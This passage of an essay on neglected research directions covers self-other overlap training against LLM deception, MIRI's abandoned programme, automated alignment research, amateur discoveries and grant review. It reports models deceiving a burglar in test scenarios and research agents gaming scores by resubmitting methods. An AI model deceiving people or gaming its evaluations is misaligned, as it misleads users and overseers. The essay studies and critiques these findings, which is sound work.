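| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

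Before training, all three models were deceptive at least 98% of the time in the escape room and the treasure hunt. So the method worked very well in new scenarios for the two larger models, but only partly or not at all for Mistral. General conversational ability hardly changed in Mistral and fell slightly in the other two.

Training all fifteen versions for this trial took only about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor. Testing took much longer, with the largest model's answers to the conversation test alone taking 34 hours.

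Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simple simulated agent that earned rewards for luring another agent into a trap. After overlap training, it behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the reward for deception remained. The amount of overlap also distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones, with 100% accuracy when averaged over at least 500 episodes.

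### What else could explain the fall

The burglar test could have refuted the method, since the rate of deceptive answers might not have fallen. It is less good at showing why the rate fell. The honest answer is always the room with the expensive object, which is also the room the model would choose for itself. A model that had become more honest would give this answer, but so would one that had begun to confuse Bob with itself or one that had just learned to name the room with the expensive object. Adding a version in which Bob asks for the cheap object would help. An honest model would then point to the cheap object, and either of the other two models probably would not.

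Critics of the method have focused on the risk that a model will confuse itself with others. Someone who asks an AI for a sandwich doesn't want it to make one for itself, and one critic considers this problem serious enough to reject the proposal. Carauleanu and colleagues had tested for something similar by having the model and Bob see the same object in different places, then asking the model where Bob thinks it is. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered perfectly and CalmeRys was right 95% of the time, so the models hadn't completely lost the distinction between themselves and Bob. But a model can know what Bob believes and still confuse what Bob wants with what it wants, as in the sandwich example.

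Other critics doubt that the effect would last, because a more capable system would know that it is not Bob and might undo the training once it could reflect on its own goals. A defender replied that the method at least changes the model's internals, and not just its behaviour, which a scheming model can fake. The worry about reflection applies to nearly every training method, so it isn't much of a reason to prefer another one.

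It is also unclear whether overlap was responsible. Across one type of layer, Gemma's overlap didn't increase, although its deceptive answers fell by about 90 percentage points. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured another type of layer and found an increase. This was a reasonable place to look, because they had trained the model on a layer of that type, and they reported both results. But because they chose the second measure after the first had failed, the increase is weaker evidence than if they had chosen that measure beforehand.

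The starting rates are unstable too. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's deceptive answers fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, while the longer version reports a fall from 73.6% to 17.3%. Small changes in wording can shift the starting rate by this much. In the longer version, calling the burglar Oliver instead of Bob raised it to 86.4%, and changing his objective and the wording of the question as well lowered it to 40.4%. The rate after training was low in nearly all of these variations, which is reassuring, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the prompt.

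A negative result on another kind of honesty training shows how much a good control can change the interpretation. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports training models on short arguments about whether an author was male or female, some ending in the true answer and others in a false one. The models then answered 90 questions on subjects censored by the Chinese state. Training reduced answers that followed the official line by about 14 percentage points, whether the training answers had been true or false. Without the false answers for comparison, the researchers could easily have reported this reduction as a gain in honesty.

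A similar control for self-other overlap would train a model to process two unrelated prompts alike, for the same number of steps. If deceptive answers fell by as much, overlap between self and other would explain little of the drop. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple, and they propose harder tests on models trained to hide their intentions for long periods. Two years later, no independent group appears to have published a replication. The first trial was encouraging enough to justify these further tests, which would also be fairly cheap, but it isn't strong evidence that the method would work on a model with deceptive aims of its own, because the prompt supplied these models' goals.

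### Why MIRI stopped

Most groups that abandon a line of research don't explain why in public. MIRI has done so twice.

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began a mostly secret programme to find new foundations for AI systems that people could align, without relying on the usual methods for training neural networks. At the end of 2019 MIRI saw steady progress but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether they had done the work badly, the domain was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong.

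Speed was part of the reason. Soares believed the field had a deadline, and that a project too slow to meet it should make way for others, even if it might eventually have succeeded. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the work. Soares still had some hope for the theory.

Other researchers can't infer much from this failure. MIRI didn't publish most of the work, so outsiders can't tell which step failed or how likely the team would have been to succeed if the theory had been right. They therefore can't work out how far the failure should lower their confidence in the theory. Tests with known answers, like the handwritten maze agents, can help to separate bad execution from bad theory, though such tests are hard to devise for entirely new foundations of AI. The failure is still some evidence against the approach. Soares and Yudkowsky knew the approach better than anyone and had strong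 reasons to want it to work, so their loss of hope should count for more than a sceptic's doubts.

It is even weaker evidence about the alignment researcher's definition, because the secret programme was separate from agent foundations. MIRI published several new ideas on agent foundations in the same year, including a mathematical framework for describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment.

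MIRI changed direction a second time in 2023, when it made policy and public communication its main priorities. It had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. It was also more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, because the public and politicians had reacted to its warnings better than it expected. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI confirmed the new priority and promised to keep supporting some technical research, although the agent foundations work ended later that year.

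This mixture of reasons makes MIRI's departure weaker evidence against agent foundations than it seems, as with the interpretability teams that changed course. MIRI's staff disagreed about the change. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research.

A commenter on the announcement argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. If so, ten of their failures may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. The commenter wanted more people to try with different assumptions. In Wu's model, a solver returns to old approaches after new ones also fail, which gives some support to reopening MIRI's approaches too. Newcomers taking either route would have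 a much better start if they could read what the secret programme tried.

### When AI runs the trials

Language models can propose hypotheses by the thousand, as they did for Bao and colleagues' survey of scientists, but somebody still has to test each one. If ideas arrive faster than anyone can test them, testing becomes the bottleneck.

If this happens in alignment, neglected directions probably don't stay neglected for lack of ideas. A researcher who designs a quick way to reject bad ideas may contribute more than one who proposes another idea.

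For some alignment problems, AI can now do the testing too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, try it on a small model for about half an hour, look at the score and propose another. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents never saw, and also worked on larger models.

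An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a full run of five cost at most $960, not counting the hardware for training. With roughly 150 methods scored in a run, that is about $6 per trial. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's time cost more than the whole run. They collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be partly due to luck.

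As trials get cheaper, agents can run more of them, and more worthless ideas will pass by luck. Suppose agents test 100 ideas like the maze definition, five of which are good, using the threshold of 15 pairs out of 20. About four good ideas and two worthless ones will pass. If the agents test those six again on new pairs, about three good ideas will remain and almost certainly no worthless ones. So part of the money saved on each trial should go to retesting the ideas that pass.

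The agents sometimes exploited luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". To prevent other forms of self-deception, Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before training, then froze the text so that nobody could adjust the explanation to fit the result. Human researchers could easily adopt this rule.

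Making trials cheap doesn't ensure that neglected ideas get tested. When the agents worked on reducing flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique, in which the model learns from its own unflattering answers. Chen and colleagues also ran agents that could proceed only if another model judged their idea sufficiently novel. These agents found more unusual methods that scored at least as well on the main tests. In a separate behavioural audit, the novel method was much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing flattery. A funder who wants automated researchers to explore will therefore have to ask for novelty explicitly and accept mixed results.

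Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers could already measure well. Without a score, an agent has nothing to improve. Many neglected problems have no score, and in agent foundations much of the work is finding out what to measure. Errors are also harder to notice in research on these problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on them could look convincing while containing critical mistakes that neither people nor AI systems detect. Even some measurable failures may remain slow to study, because they appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and a researcher can't run hundreds of trials of that length.

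The alignment researcher could use AI agents for much of her maze trial. They could write the code, train the forty maze agents and run the comparison with the simpler method, which might cut the trial from six weeks to one. She would still have to decide whether success in a maze has anything to do with goals in a language model. She could use some of the time saved to ask her sceptical colleague what result would change his mind.

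## Working as an amateur or an outsider

An alignment researcher who lives on fellowships or short contracts has to produce results on someone else's timetable. A dentist or programmer who does alignment research as an amateur can spend five years of evenings on a definition of a goal, fail, and still have his job. The career risk that keeps professionals away from low-prior problems hardly affects him. He may also know a method from his own work that nobody in alignment has thought of using.

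But he works slowly. At eight hours a week, a six-week full-time trial of about 240 hours takes him thirty weeks, and a one-year project takes five years. If alignment has a deadline, that is a serious handicap. He has no colleague to tell him that his idea fails for a well-known reason, and no equipment beyond what he can afford to rent. Failed attempts often go unpublished, so people hear of them mainly through conversations he isn't part of. If he does find something, he still has to persuade an expert to read it.

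### When companies ask strangers

The best data on outsiders come from InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems that anyone may try to solve for a cash prize. In most cases the company's own scientists had already tried and failed, sometimes for years. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 of these problems, which 26 firms had posted to as many as 80,000 registered solvers. The average prize was about $30,000. The firms judged submissions without knowing who had sent them, and declared 49 of the problems solved, or 29.5%.

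To find out who wins, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got 320 complete responses, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their expertise, from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point on this scale raised their chances of winning by 3.3%.

The effect is small, and the evidence for it is weak. It was no longer statistically significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani removed the entries by teams. The average rating was only 2.9, so most entrants were working inside their own field or near its edge. Of the entrants, 65% had doctorates and another 19% had other advanced degrees. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others, and nearly three quarters of winners built on solutions that they or someone else already had. For example, one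 firm couldn't interpret a toxicology result, and a protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods that were routine in her field. So the study supports asking experts from neighbouring fields much more than asking untrained amateurs. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that the benefit of distance reverses beyond some point, and that people who were too far away didn't enter.

Women were also more likely to win than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani had predicted because science has often kept women out of its central positions. They also suggest that women may enter only when confident of their solution. Only nine of the 59 winners were women, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

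For open research questions, the main obstacle is that somebody must first write down the problem and the criteria for a solution. InnoCentive's staff helped each firm to do this in two or three pages, and Jeppesen and Lakhani consider such criteria essential to this way of solving problems. "Work out what it takes for a system to have a goal" has no such criteria, so nobody could say who had won. The alignment researcher could, however, post her maze test and ask strangers to predict which agent in each pair will adapt. A crystallographer might do well at that without having read a paper on alignment.

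### A graph that needs five colours

In 1950, Edward Nelson, a student at the University of Chicago, asked how many colours it takes to paint every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians soon showed that the answer, called the chromatic number of the plane, was at least four and at most seven. Nobody improved either limit until 2018, when Aubrey de Grey showed that four colours are not enough.

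De Grey was an amateur in mathematics, but he could program and had known mathematicians for thirty years. He had learned about graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines, from mathematicians he met through the board game Othello. He was the chief science officer of an organisation that works on reversing ageing. Quanta Magazine's *Decades-Old Graph Problem Yields to Amateur Mathematician* (2018) reports that he returned to mathematics now and then as a rest from his job, and worked on this problem over Christmas.

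To rule out four colours, it is enough to find a finite set of points that nobody can paint with four. De Grey (2018), in *The chromatic number of the plane is at least 5*, starts with seven points, the centre and corners of a hexagon with sides of length one. If someone paints them with four colours, three of the corners may or may not form a triangle of a single colour. De Grey then builds two larger sets:

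- The first contains 52 of these hexagons, placed so that any painting with four colours gives at least one of them a single-coloured triangle.
- The second surrounds one hexagon with so many other points that no painting with four colours can give it such a triangle.

He puts a copy of the second set around each of the 52 hexagons in the first. With only four colours, at least one hexagon would have to have a single-coloured triangle, but none of them can, so four colours aren't enough. The combined set has 20,425 points, which he later reduced to 1,581.

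The second set was the difficult part. De Grey's first family of candidates failed, even with more than 1,000 points, so he allowed lines in more directions and tried again. He wrote a program that checked the successful candidate in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

Seven people then tested his graphs with their own code, and others confirmed the smaller one with standard software for logic problems. An open online collaboration called Polymath set out to shrink it further. *Computing Small Unit-Distance Graphs with Chromatic Number 5* (Heule, 2018) reduced it to 553 points within weeks, and *Coloring distance graphs on the plane* (2022) reports a record of 509 by 2022. Exoo and Ismailescu (2018) published a different proof the month after de Grey's paper, and Parts (2020) published one that people can check by hand. Both papers have the same main title as de Grey's.

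The problem suited an outsider because he could understand it quickly, work on it with a laptop and produce a result that strangers could check without trusting him. *Внутренняя модель OpenAI получила 372 новых решения математических задач* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model has since proved, in October 2026, that five colours aren't enough either, so the answer must be six or seven.

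### A tile that never repeats

Square tiles cover a floor in a pattern that repeats. For decades mathematicians wondered whether a single shape could cover an infinite floor but only in patterns that never repeat. In the 1970s, Roger Penrose did it with two shapes. Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematics for the public, called the one-shape version the major unsolved problem in the field and said most mathematicians doubted such a shape existed, which made it a low-prior problem.

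DT Next's *Elusive 'Einstein' solves a longstanding math problem* recounts how David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire with no mathematical training, had tried for a decade to solve the einstein problem without success. In November 2022 he made a hat-shaped tile with a puzzle program and noticed that copies of it kept fitting together without settling into a repeating pattern. He cut out 30 copies from card, then 30 more, and still couldn't find a repeat. He wrote to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist he knew from an online community of tiling enthusiasts.

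Kaplan had a program that surrounds a tile with ring after ring of copies. Among shapes that eventually get stuck, the record was six rings. The hat reached 16 before Kaplan stopped the program, so it either covered the plane or broke the record by at least ten rings. Two more people joined in January, including Joseph Myers, a software engineer with a doctorate in combinatorics. In just over a week, he proved that the pattern never repeats. He showed that hats group into larger shapes, which group into still larger versions of themselves without end, and that hats can't cover the plane in any other way. Smith, Myers and colleagues published the proof in *An aperiodic monotile* (2023).

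Some people objected that the pattern also uses the hat's mirror image, which they counted as a second shape. Smith then noticed that a related tile, which the group had set aside, led to one that needs no reflections. Malay Mail (2023) reported this second discovery only about two months after the first.

Marjorie Senechal, a tiling researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Hobbyist Finds Math’s Elusive ‘Einstein’ Tile* (2023), suggested that professionals may have missed the hat because of what they knew. Regular pentagons can't tile a floor, so shapes with fivefold symmetry seemed a natural place to look for patterns that never repeat, but the hat has no symmetry. She also wondered whether hobbyists benefit from not knowing how hard the problem is.

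It is difficult to say how much of Smith's success was luck. *The Path to Aperiodic Monotiles* (Kaplan, 2025) reports that Myers found no aperiodic monotile among trillions of shapes built from squares, hexagons or triangles. The hat consists of eight small kites, and a later search through 500 billion kite-based shapes turned up only the hat and another of Smith's tiles, the turtle, which has ten. Smith had much better odds of finding the hat than one would guess from those numbers, because a hobbyist begins with small shapes, of which there are far fewer, though he still had to recognise that it was unusual.

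Smith could get a hearing because, before he had anything to announce, he already knew someone who could test his tile. De Grey had a similar advantage through his old acquaintances in graph theory. An amateur in alignment who waits for a breakthrough before talking to anyone in the field gives up that advantage.

### Independent work in alignment

Alignment has several well-known findings from outside the big laboratories, although some of their authors had more support than the word "independent" suggests.

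In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described a way to look inside GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that anyone could download. GPT-2 processes text through a series of layers and turns the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. *interpreting GPT* applies that final step to the earlier layers instead. The resulting predictions often make sense, and they tend to get closer to the model's final answer from layer to layer. This technique, which nostalgebraist called the *logit lens*, needs no extra training. The post included code, so readers could try it the same day. Because nostalgebraist is a pseudonym, it is hard to say what position or funding the blogger had, if any.

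The method has lasted, though later work corrected it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to give plausible predictions on some other models, and introduces a version that trains a small translator for each layer. A teaching chapter from the Bau Lab, which studies the insides of neural networks, still introduces the subject with the original technique and credits "an anonymous blog post".

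Three years later, Rumbelow and Watkins found strings of text, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave very oddly. Some led a model to insult the user, and many made GPT-3 give varying answers at a setting where its answers should always be the same. The pair did the research over two months at SERI-MATS, the training programme now called MATS, so they weren't amateurs working alone. But neither was employed by a large laboratory, and they still found a failure in OpenAI's models that nobody had documented.

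Other researchers soon worked out the cause. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and developers choose the list of tokens separately from training the model. Some tokens on the list hardly ever appear in the training text, so the model never learns what to do with them. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, analysed many models and developed methods for finding these *glitch tokens* automatically, which developers can run as a routine check before release. The result was useful, though fairly narrow for alignment.

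People outside the large companies also helped to start the work on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into readable features. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs and two others showed that the method worked on small language models, a few weeks before Anthropic published more detailed results. Their listed affiliations included MATS, a student group in Bristol, the young nonprofit Apollo Research and EleutherAI, which began as an online group of volunteers. By 2025, research on sparse autoencoders was one of the busiest agendas in interpretability, despite Google DeepMind's disappointments with it.

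In all three cases, the work used small or publicly accessible models and produced something a stranger could reproduce. The alignment researcher's definition of a goal is harder to pass on, because readers have to follow the mathematics and then decide whether it describes what people mean by a goal, which no program can decide for them.

### Counting the people who failed

Other amateurs besides Smith have made discoveries about tiling. Robert Ammann, a mail sorter, independently discovered one of Penrose's sets of tiles. Marjorie Rice, a Californian housewife, found new pentagons that tile the plane. In the 2000s Joan Taylor, an amateur in Tasmania, found a shape whose tilings never repeat, though it comes in several disconnected pieces. We can't work out an amateur's odds from these four successes in fifty years, because hobbyists who find nothing don't report it and so nobody knows how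 many tried. If a thousand made a serious attempt in that time, one in 250 succeeded, but if a hundred thousand did, it was one in 25,000.

InnoCentive is a rare case where somebody kept count:

| Stage | People | Share who eventually won |
|---|---|---|
| Opened at least one full problem statement | 14,659 | 0.4% |
| Submitted at least one solution | 993 | 5.9% |
| Won a prize | 59 | |

The solutions also took a lot of work. The 166 problems drew about ten submissions each. If the hours reported in the survey are typical of both winners and losers, the submissions took roughly 60,000 hours in total, or about 1,200 for every problem solved. That is around seven months of full-time work per solution, most of it unpaid, though the arrangement was worthwhile for the companies and the 59 winners.

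These rates are probably higher than an amateur should expect on an open question. Most of the entrants were trained scientists, and they could choose problems that suited them from a large set. The companies had also picked problems they thought an outsider might solve.

Nobody has published a comparable count for alignment. The online forums where nostalgebraist and other independent researchers post their work contain thousands of contributions. Sorting the serious research attempts from the commentary would take someone with good judgement a long time, and deciding which ones led anywhere would take longer. People who gave up before posting wouldn't appear. An open contest with a fixed deadline, such as some of the alignment prizes, at least records how many people entered and lost.

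A low success rate matters less to the field than to the amateur. If 500 people each spend their evenings on an unlikely idea and one succeeds, the field gains a result and only has to check what they send in. The other 499 have wasted their evenings unless they enjoyed the work. Smith likes playing with shapes and de Grey does mathematics to relax, so both would have gotten something out of the work even if they had failed. Someone who gives up a salary to work alone on alignment is taking a very different risk, and can learn almost nothing about their odds from these success stories.

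### What AI adds

In 2026, general-purpose AI models made one kind of amateur research much easier. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes how Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809, which had been ignored in an online archive. The model broke the code in six hours, and Church said he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period.

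The AI model that decoded Napoleon's cipher had only a blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal. *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (The News International, 2026) points out that the model both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists. An amateur used to need both skills, or friends who had them.

Church thinks AI mostly contributes persistence. Historians already had methods that work on such ciphers, but these take weeks, and historians have more important problems to solve. So the letter had gone unread largely because deciphering it took so much work. This kind of neglect is weak evidence about whether an attempt will succeed, though it does suggest that most of these letters aren't worth much to historians. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October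 that people had cracked most of them with AI since mid-September. Those that remain tend to have less related material for a model to work with.

Ciphers suit this approach because decoding a long message with the wrong key usually produces gibberish. Church still spent some evenings going over his solution, then asked Tomokiyo to verify it. Short messages are riskier, since several keys may produce something readable. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that one of Anthropic's models had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and remarked that AI is good at work that requires a lot of searching and testing. That cipher had two lines, while the letter to the general had two dozen. Within two hours, a commenter linked to a claimed refutation.

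Most alignment ideas are more like the two-line cipher. An amateur can now ask a model to develop his definition of a goal, write the code, run the maze trial and produce a fluent paper, but none of this shows that the definition will still work on a system that is trying to hide its goals. He may also be less able than a professional to notice errors in the argument. Because everyone else can get the same help, experts will probably receive many more papers like his.

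Suppose an expert receives 200 proposals from strangers, and one of them is good. If each takes three hours to read, reading them all would take 600 hours, and she will sensibly refuse to start. If each comes with a test she can run and understand in ten minutes, checking them all would take about 33 hours. An outsider with an alignment idea therefore has a strong reason to look for a part of it that a stranger can check quickly, even if that isn't the part he cares about most. A glitch token, for example, is easy to check because a sceptic only has to type it into the model.

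An amateur shouldn't expect to have the easily checked problems to himself, because AI systems solve those best. A fellow codebreaker told Tomokiyo, "I feel useless." People are more often left to decide which questions matter and whether an answer is any good, and an amateur usually needs an expert's help with both.

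## How grant reviewers treat risky proposals

A researcher who can't pursue an unlikely idea in their spare time usually has to persuade a panel of experts to fund it. Many scientists think these panels penalize risky proposals. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by a programme called Fast Grants, in which 78% said that without constraints from funding agencies they would change their research significantly, for instance by testing hypotheses that others expect to fail. But people whose proposals are rejected have a reason to blame the reviewers, so complaints like these are weak evidence that risky proposals do worse.

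### Renewals at the National Institutes of Health

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied the R01, the standard NIH grant for a scientist who runs a laboratory. When an R01 ends, the scientist can compete for another round of funding, and a panel of experts scores the application. The data cover 103,164 rounds between 1980 and 2015, and the NIH renewed 45.2% of them.

Azoulay and Greenblatt aimed to estimate the *risk penalty*, which is how much less likely a risky project is to be supported than a less risky one, other things equal. They inferred how risky each grant was from the papers it produced, using four measures because no single one covers everything people mean by risk.

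| Measure | What makes a grant count as risky | Gap in renewal, safest minus riskiest tenth | Same gap, also allowing for the grant's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Its most cited and least cited papers are far apart | 9.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Disruption | Later papers cite its work but not the research it built on | 11.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Pivoting | It combines subjects that the scientist hadn't combined in the previous five years | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
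| Standing out | It combines subjects that no other grant from the same panel and year combined | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

The gaps are in percentage points and are adjusted for the scientists' age, sex, degree, earlier citations and earlier funding, and for the panel, year and institution. For disruption, the tenths refer to all biomedical papers of the same year, not to grants. Since fewer than half of all grants are renewed, a gap of 9.5 points means that the riskiest grants are about a fifth less likely to be renewed.

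It is hard to say whether the comparison should also control for the number and quality of a grant's papers. Panels look at what a scientist published with the last grant, and someone who published little may be less able. But risky projects often yield fewer papers because they are risky, so controlling for papers also removes part of the penalty being measured. Azoulay and Greenblatt report results with and without this control. With it, the gaps for extreme outcomes and disruption shrink by more than half, but the gap for pivoting grows.

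Some of these gaps come more from rewarding safe work than from punishing risky work. The least disruptive grants did 8.9 points better than those in the middle, while the most disruptive did only 2.2 points worse. After adjusting for papers, the most disruptive grants did slightly better than those in the middle.

Pivoting is the measure most relevant to an alignment researcher who leaves interpretability for agent foundations. Azoulay and Greenblatt found a penalty of about the same size when they looked separately at grants whose original proposals already departed from the scientist's previous work. So a scientist could win a grant for a new direction, do what the proposal promised and still have a lower chance of renewal.

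These are associations, and Azoulay and Greenblatt don't claim that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates. Scientists who often change topics may differ from others in ways that panels can see but the data don't record. A standard sensitivity test suggests that these unmeasured differences would have to matter at least as much as all the measured ones to fully account for the gaps. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

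Measuring risk by results also causes problems. A cautious project that yields one good paper and one careless one will look risky on the extreme-outcomes measure, and the panel may be objecting to the carelessness. Most of the measures require papers, so they leave out bold projects that produced none. The public records also contain only grants that had already won funding once. If the first panel rejected the boldest proposals, the full penalty for risk would be larger than the penalty at renewal, so Azoulay and Greenblatt treat their figures as a lower bound.

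### Is the penalty too large?

Azoulay and Greenblatt have two reasons to think that the NIH is too reluctant to renew risky grants, though a funder might be right to renew them less often than safer ones.

They argue that a sensible funder would tolerate the most risk where it knows least, because that is where it would learn the most from a trial. The NIH seems to do the reverse. On most of the measures, the penalty for risk was larger for scientists on their first R01, for those early in their careers and for more novel research, and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. However, the penalty clearly grew with novelty on only two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out, and there were too few Academy members for a precise estimate. The heavier penalty on newcomers could also have an innocent explanation, since inexperienced scientists may be more overconfident.

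Their other argument looks at what happened to the risky grants that did win renewal. If panels hold risky proposals to a higher standard, the ones that pass should turn out better than the safe ones that pass. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted how often patents cited the papers from renewed grants, and the riskier grants did better on all four measures. (For extreme outcomes, the result reversed after they allowed for the earlier round's papers.)

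However, risky grants could do better on average even if panels held all proposals to the same standard. Suppose safe proposals have expected values spread evenly between 9 and 11, risky ones have expected values spread evenly between 0 and 30, and a panel funds everything above 10. The funded safe proposals will average 10.5 and the funded risky ones 20. Detecting a double standard would require comparing the proposals that barely passed, but the public data don't include the scores needed to identify them. The patent result is therefore consistent with an excessive penalty on risky proposals but doesn't establish one.

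### Why novelty sometimes helps

More novel NIH grants were more likely to be renewed, and this advantage was about as large as the disadvantage for riskier grants. But several other studies have found that reviewers give novel proposals lower scores.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a university grant competition and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, creating 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. This let them tell whether a low score reflected the proposal or the reviewer's own field. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. Random assignment helps less with the novelty finding, because novelty wasn't assigned at random and the most novel proposals may also have been weaker. The stakes were also lower than at the NIH.

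*The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises a study by Veugelers, Wang and Stephan of applicants to the European Research Council. Applicants who had published risky work were less likely to win a grant than those who hadn't, even if they had highly cited papers. Early-career winners went on to do more risky research than early-career applicants who lost, but winning had no such effect on senior scientists. The paper also describes a Swiss programme in which scientists with a record of novel research got lower ratings and fewer awards.

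The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Veugelers and colleagues used the novelty of applicants' past papers as a proxy for risk, whereas Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty and risk separately. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because novelty was still associated with more renewals at the NIH when Azoulay and Greenblatt left risk out of the calculation.

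The timing of the review probably matters more. Reviewers of a first application see only a plan for something new, and they may doubt that it will work. At renewal, they can read the papers. The novel projects that reach renewal have also passed a stricter selection. If a panel receives 100 ordinary and 100 novel proposals with the same range of quality, and funds the best 20 ordinary ones but only the best 10 novel ones, the funded novel projects will be better on average. They should then do well at renewal if reviewers worry less about novelty once there are results.

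Azoulay and Greenblatt also count a combination of subjects as novel if it first appeared within the previous three years. By this standard, someone who took up sparse autoencoders in 2025 was doing novel work in alignment, even though they were following a trend. Panels may well reward such work, since it looks new and carries little risk. But the results were similar for combinations less than a year old, so trend-following explains at most part of the findings.

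Even on first applications, the evidence isn't all one way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human selectors favoured the proposals that people had rated as more novel. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did not. (People may also be more inclined to call a proposal novel when they already like it.)

If timing is the main explanation, an alignment researcher with an unusual idea should expect its novelty to count against her when she first applies and in her favour once she has results.

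### Panels that want agreement

A panel can penalise risky proposals even if none of its members dislikes risk. Experts are likely to disagree more about a risky proposal, so its chance of funding depends on how the panel combines their scores.

Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 5. The first gets five 4s, and the second gets 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2. Both average 4, so a panel that ranks by the average will treat them equally. A panel that rejects anything with a score below 3 will fund only the first, even though three reviewers gave the second the top score.

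Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, varied the distribution of reviewers' scores and asked scientists which proposals they would support. The scientists tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers over those with the same average score and more agreement. This suggests that panels that insist on consensus are more cautious than the scientists they serve. The choice was hypothetical, though, and scientists may be more willing to take risks when they have no budget to defend. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of risk, since reviewers may disagree because a proposal is badly written.

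Discussion can make panels even more cautious. In another experiment that Azoulay and Greenblatt describe, reviewers saw their colleagues' scores before finalizing their own. They lowered their scores more after seeing criticism than they raised them after seeing praise. The score of a proposal that three reviewers liked and two disliked would therefore tend to fall.

### The case for caution

Reviewers who discount risky proposals may be correcting for overconfidence. Suppose applicants with safe projects claim an 80% chance of success and achieve 70%, while applicants with long shots claim 20% and achieve 5%. Taking these claims at face value would overrate the long shots fourfold and the safe projects only slightly. A reviewer who knows the true rates will therefore discount the long shots much more, and she will look biased against risk in the data.

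Public funders also have to answer for failures. Politicians who control the budget may want to see steady progress, and a long series of failed projects with one major success every ten years is hard to defend at a hearing. This gives funders a political reason to avoid risk, though not a scientific one, since they can't support any research if they lose their budget.

The simplest argument is that most unlikely ideas are wrong. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some recent evidence. It had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared them with human papers published in 2026. Experts then reviewed a selection without knowing which proposals came from a model. The AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst, which the paper takes as a sign that these were weak directions and not missed opportunities. So an idea that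 a model can easily generate but nobody takes up is probably bad. However, the experts were judging how well the proposals would do, and nobody carried them out. Experts prejudiced against unusual ideas would have given similar scores.

These arguments justify some penalty, but they don't establish how large it should be. To decide that, a funder would need to know how often unlikely projects succeed, and it can't learn this if it never funds any. It could find out fairly cheaply by recording reviewers' estimates and funding a few proposals it would normally reject.

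### Sixty projects from 800 applications

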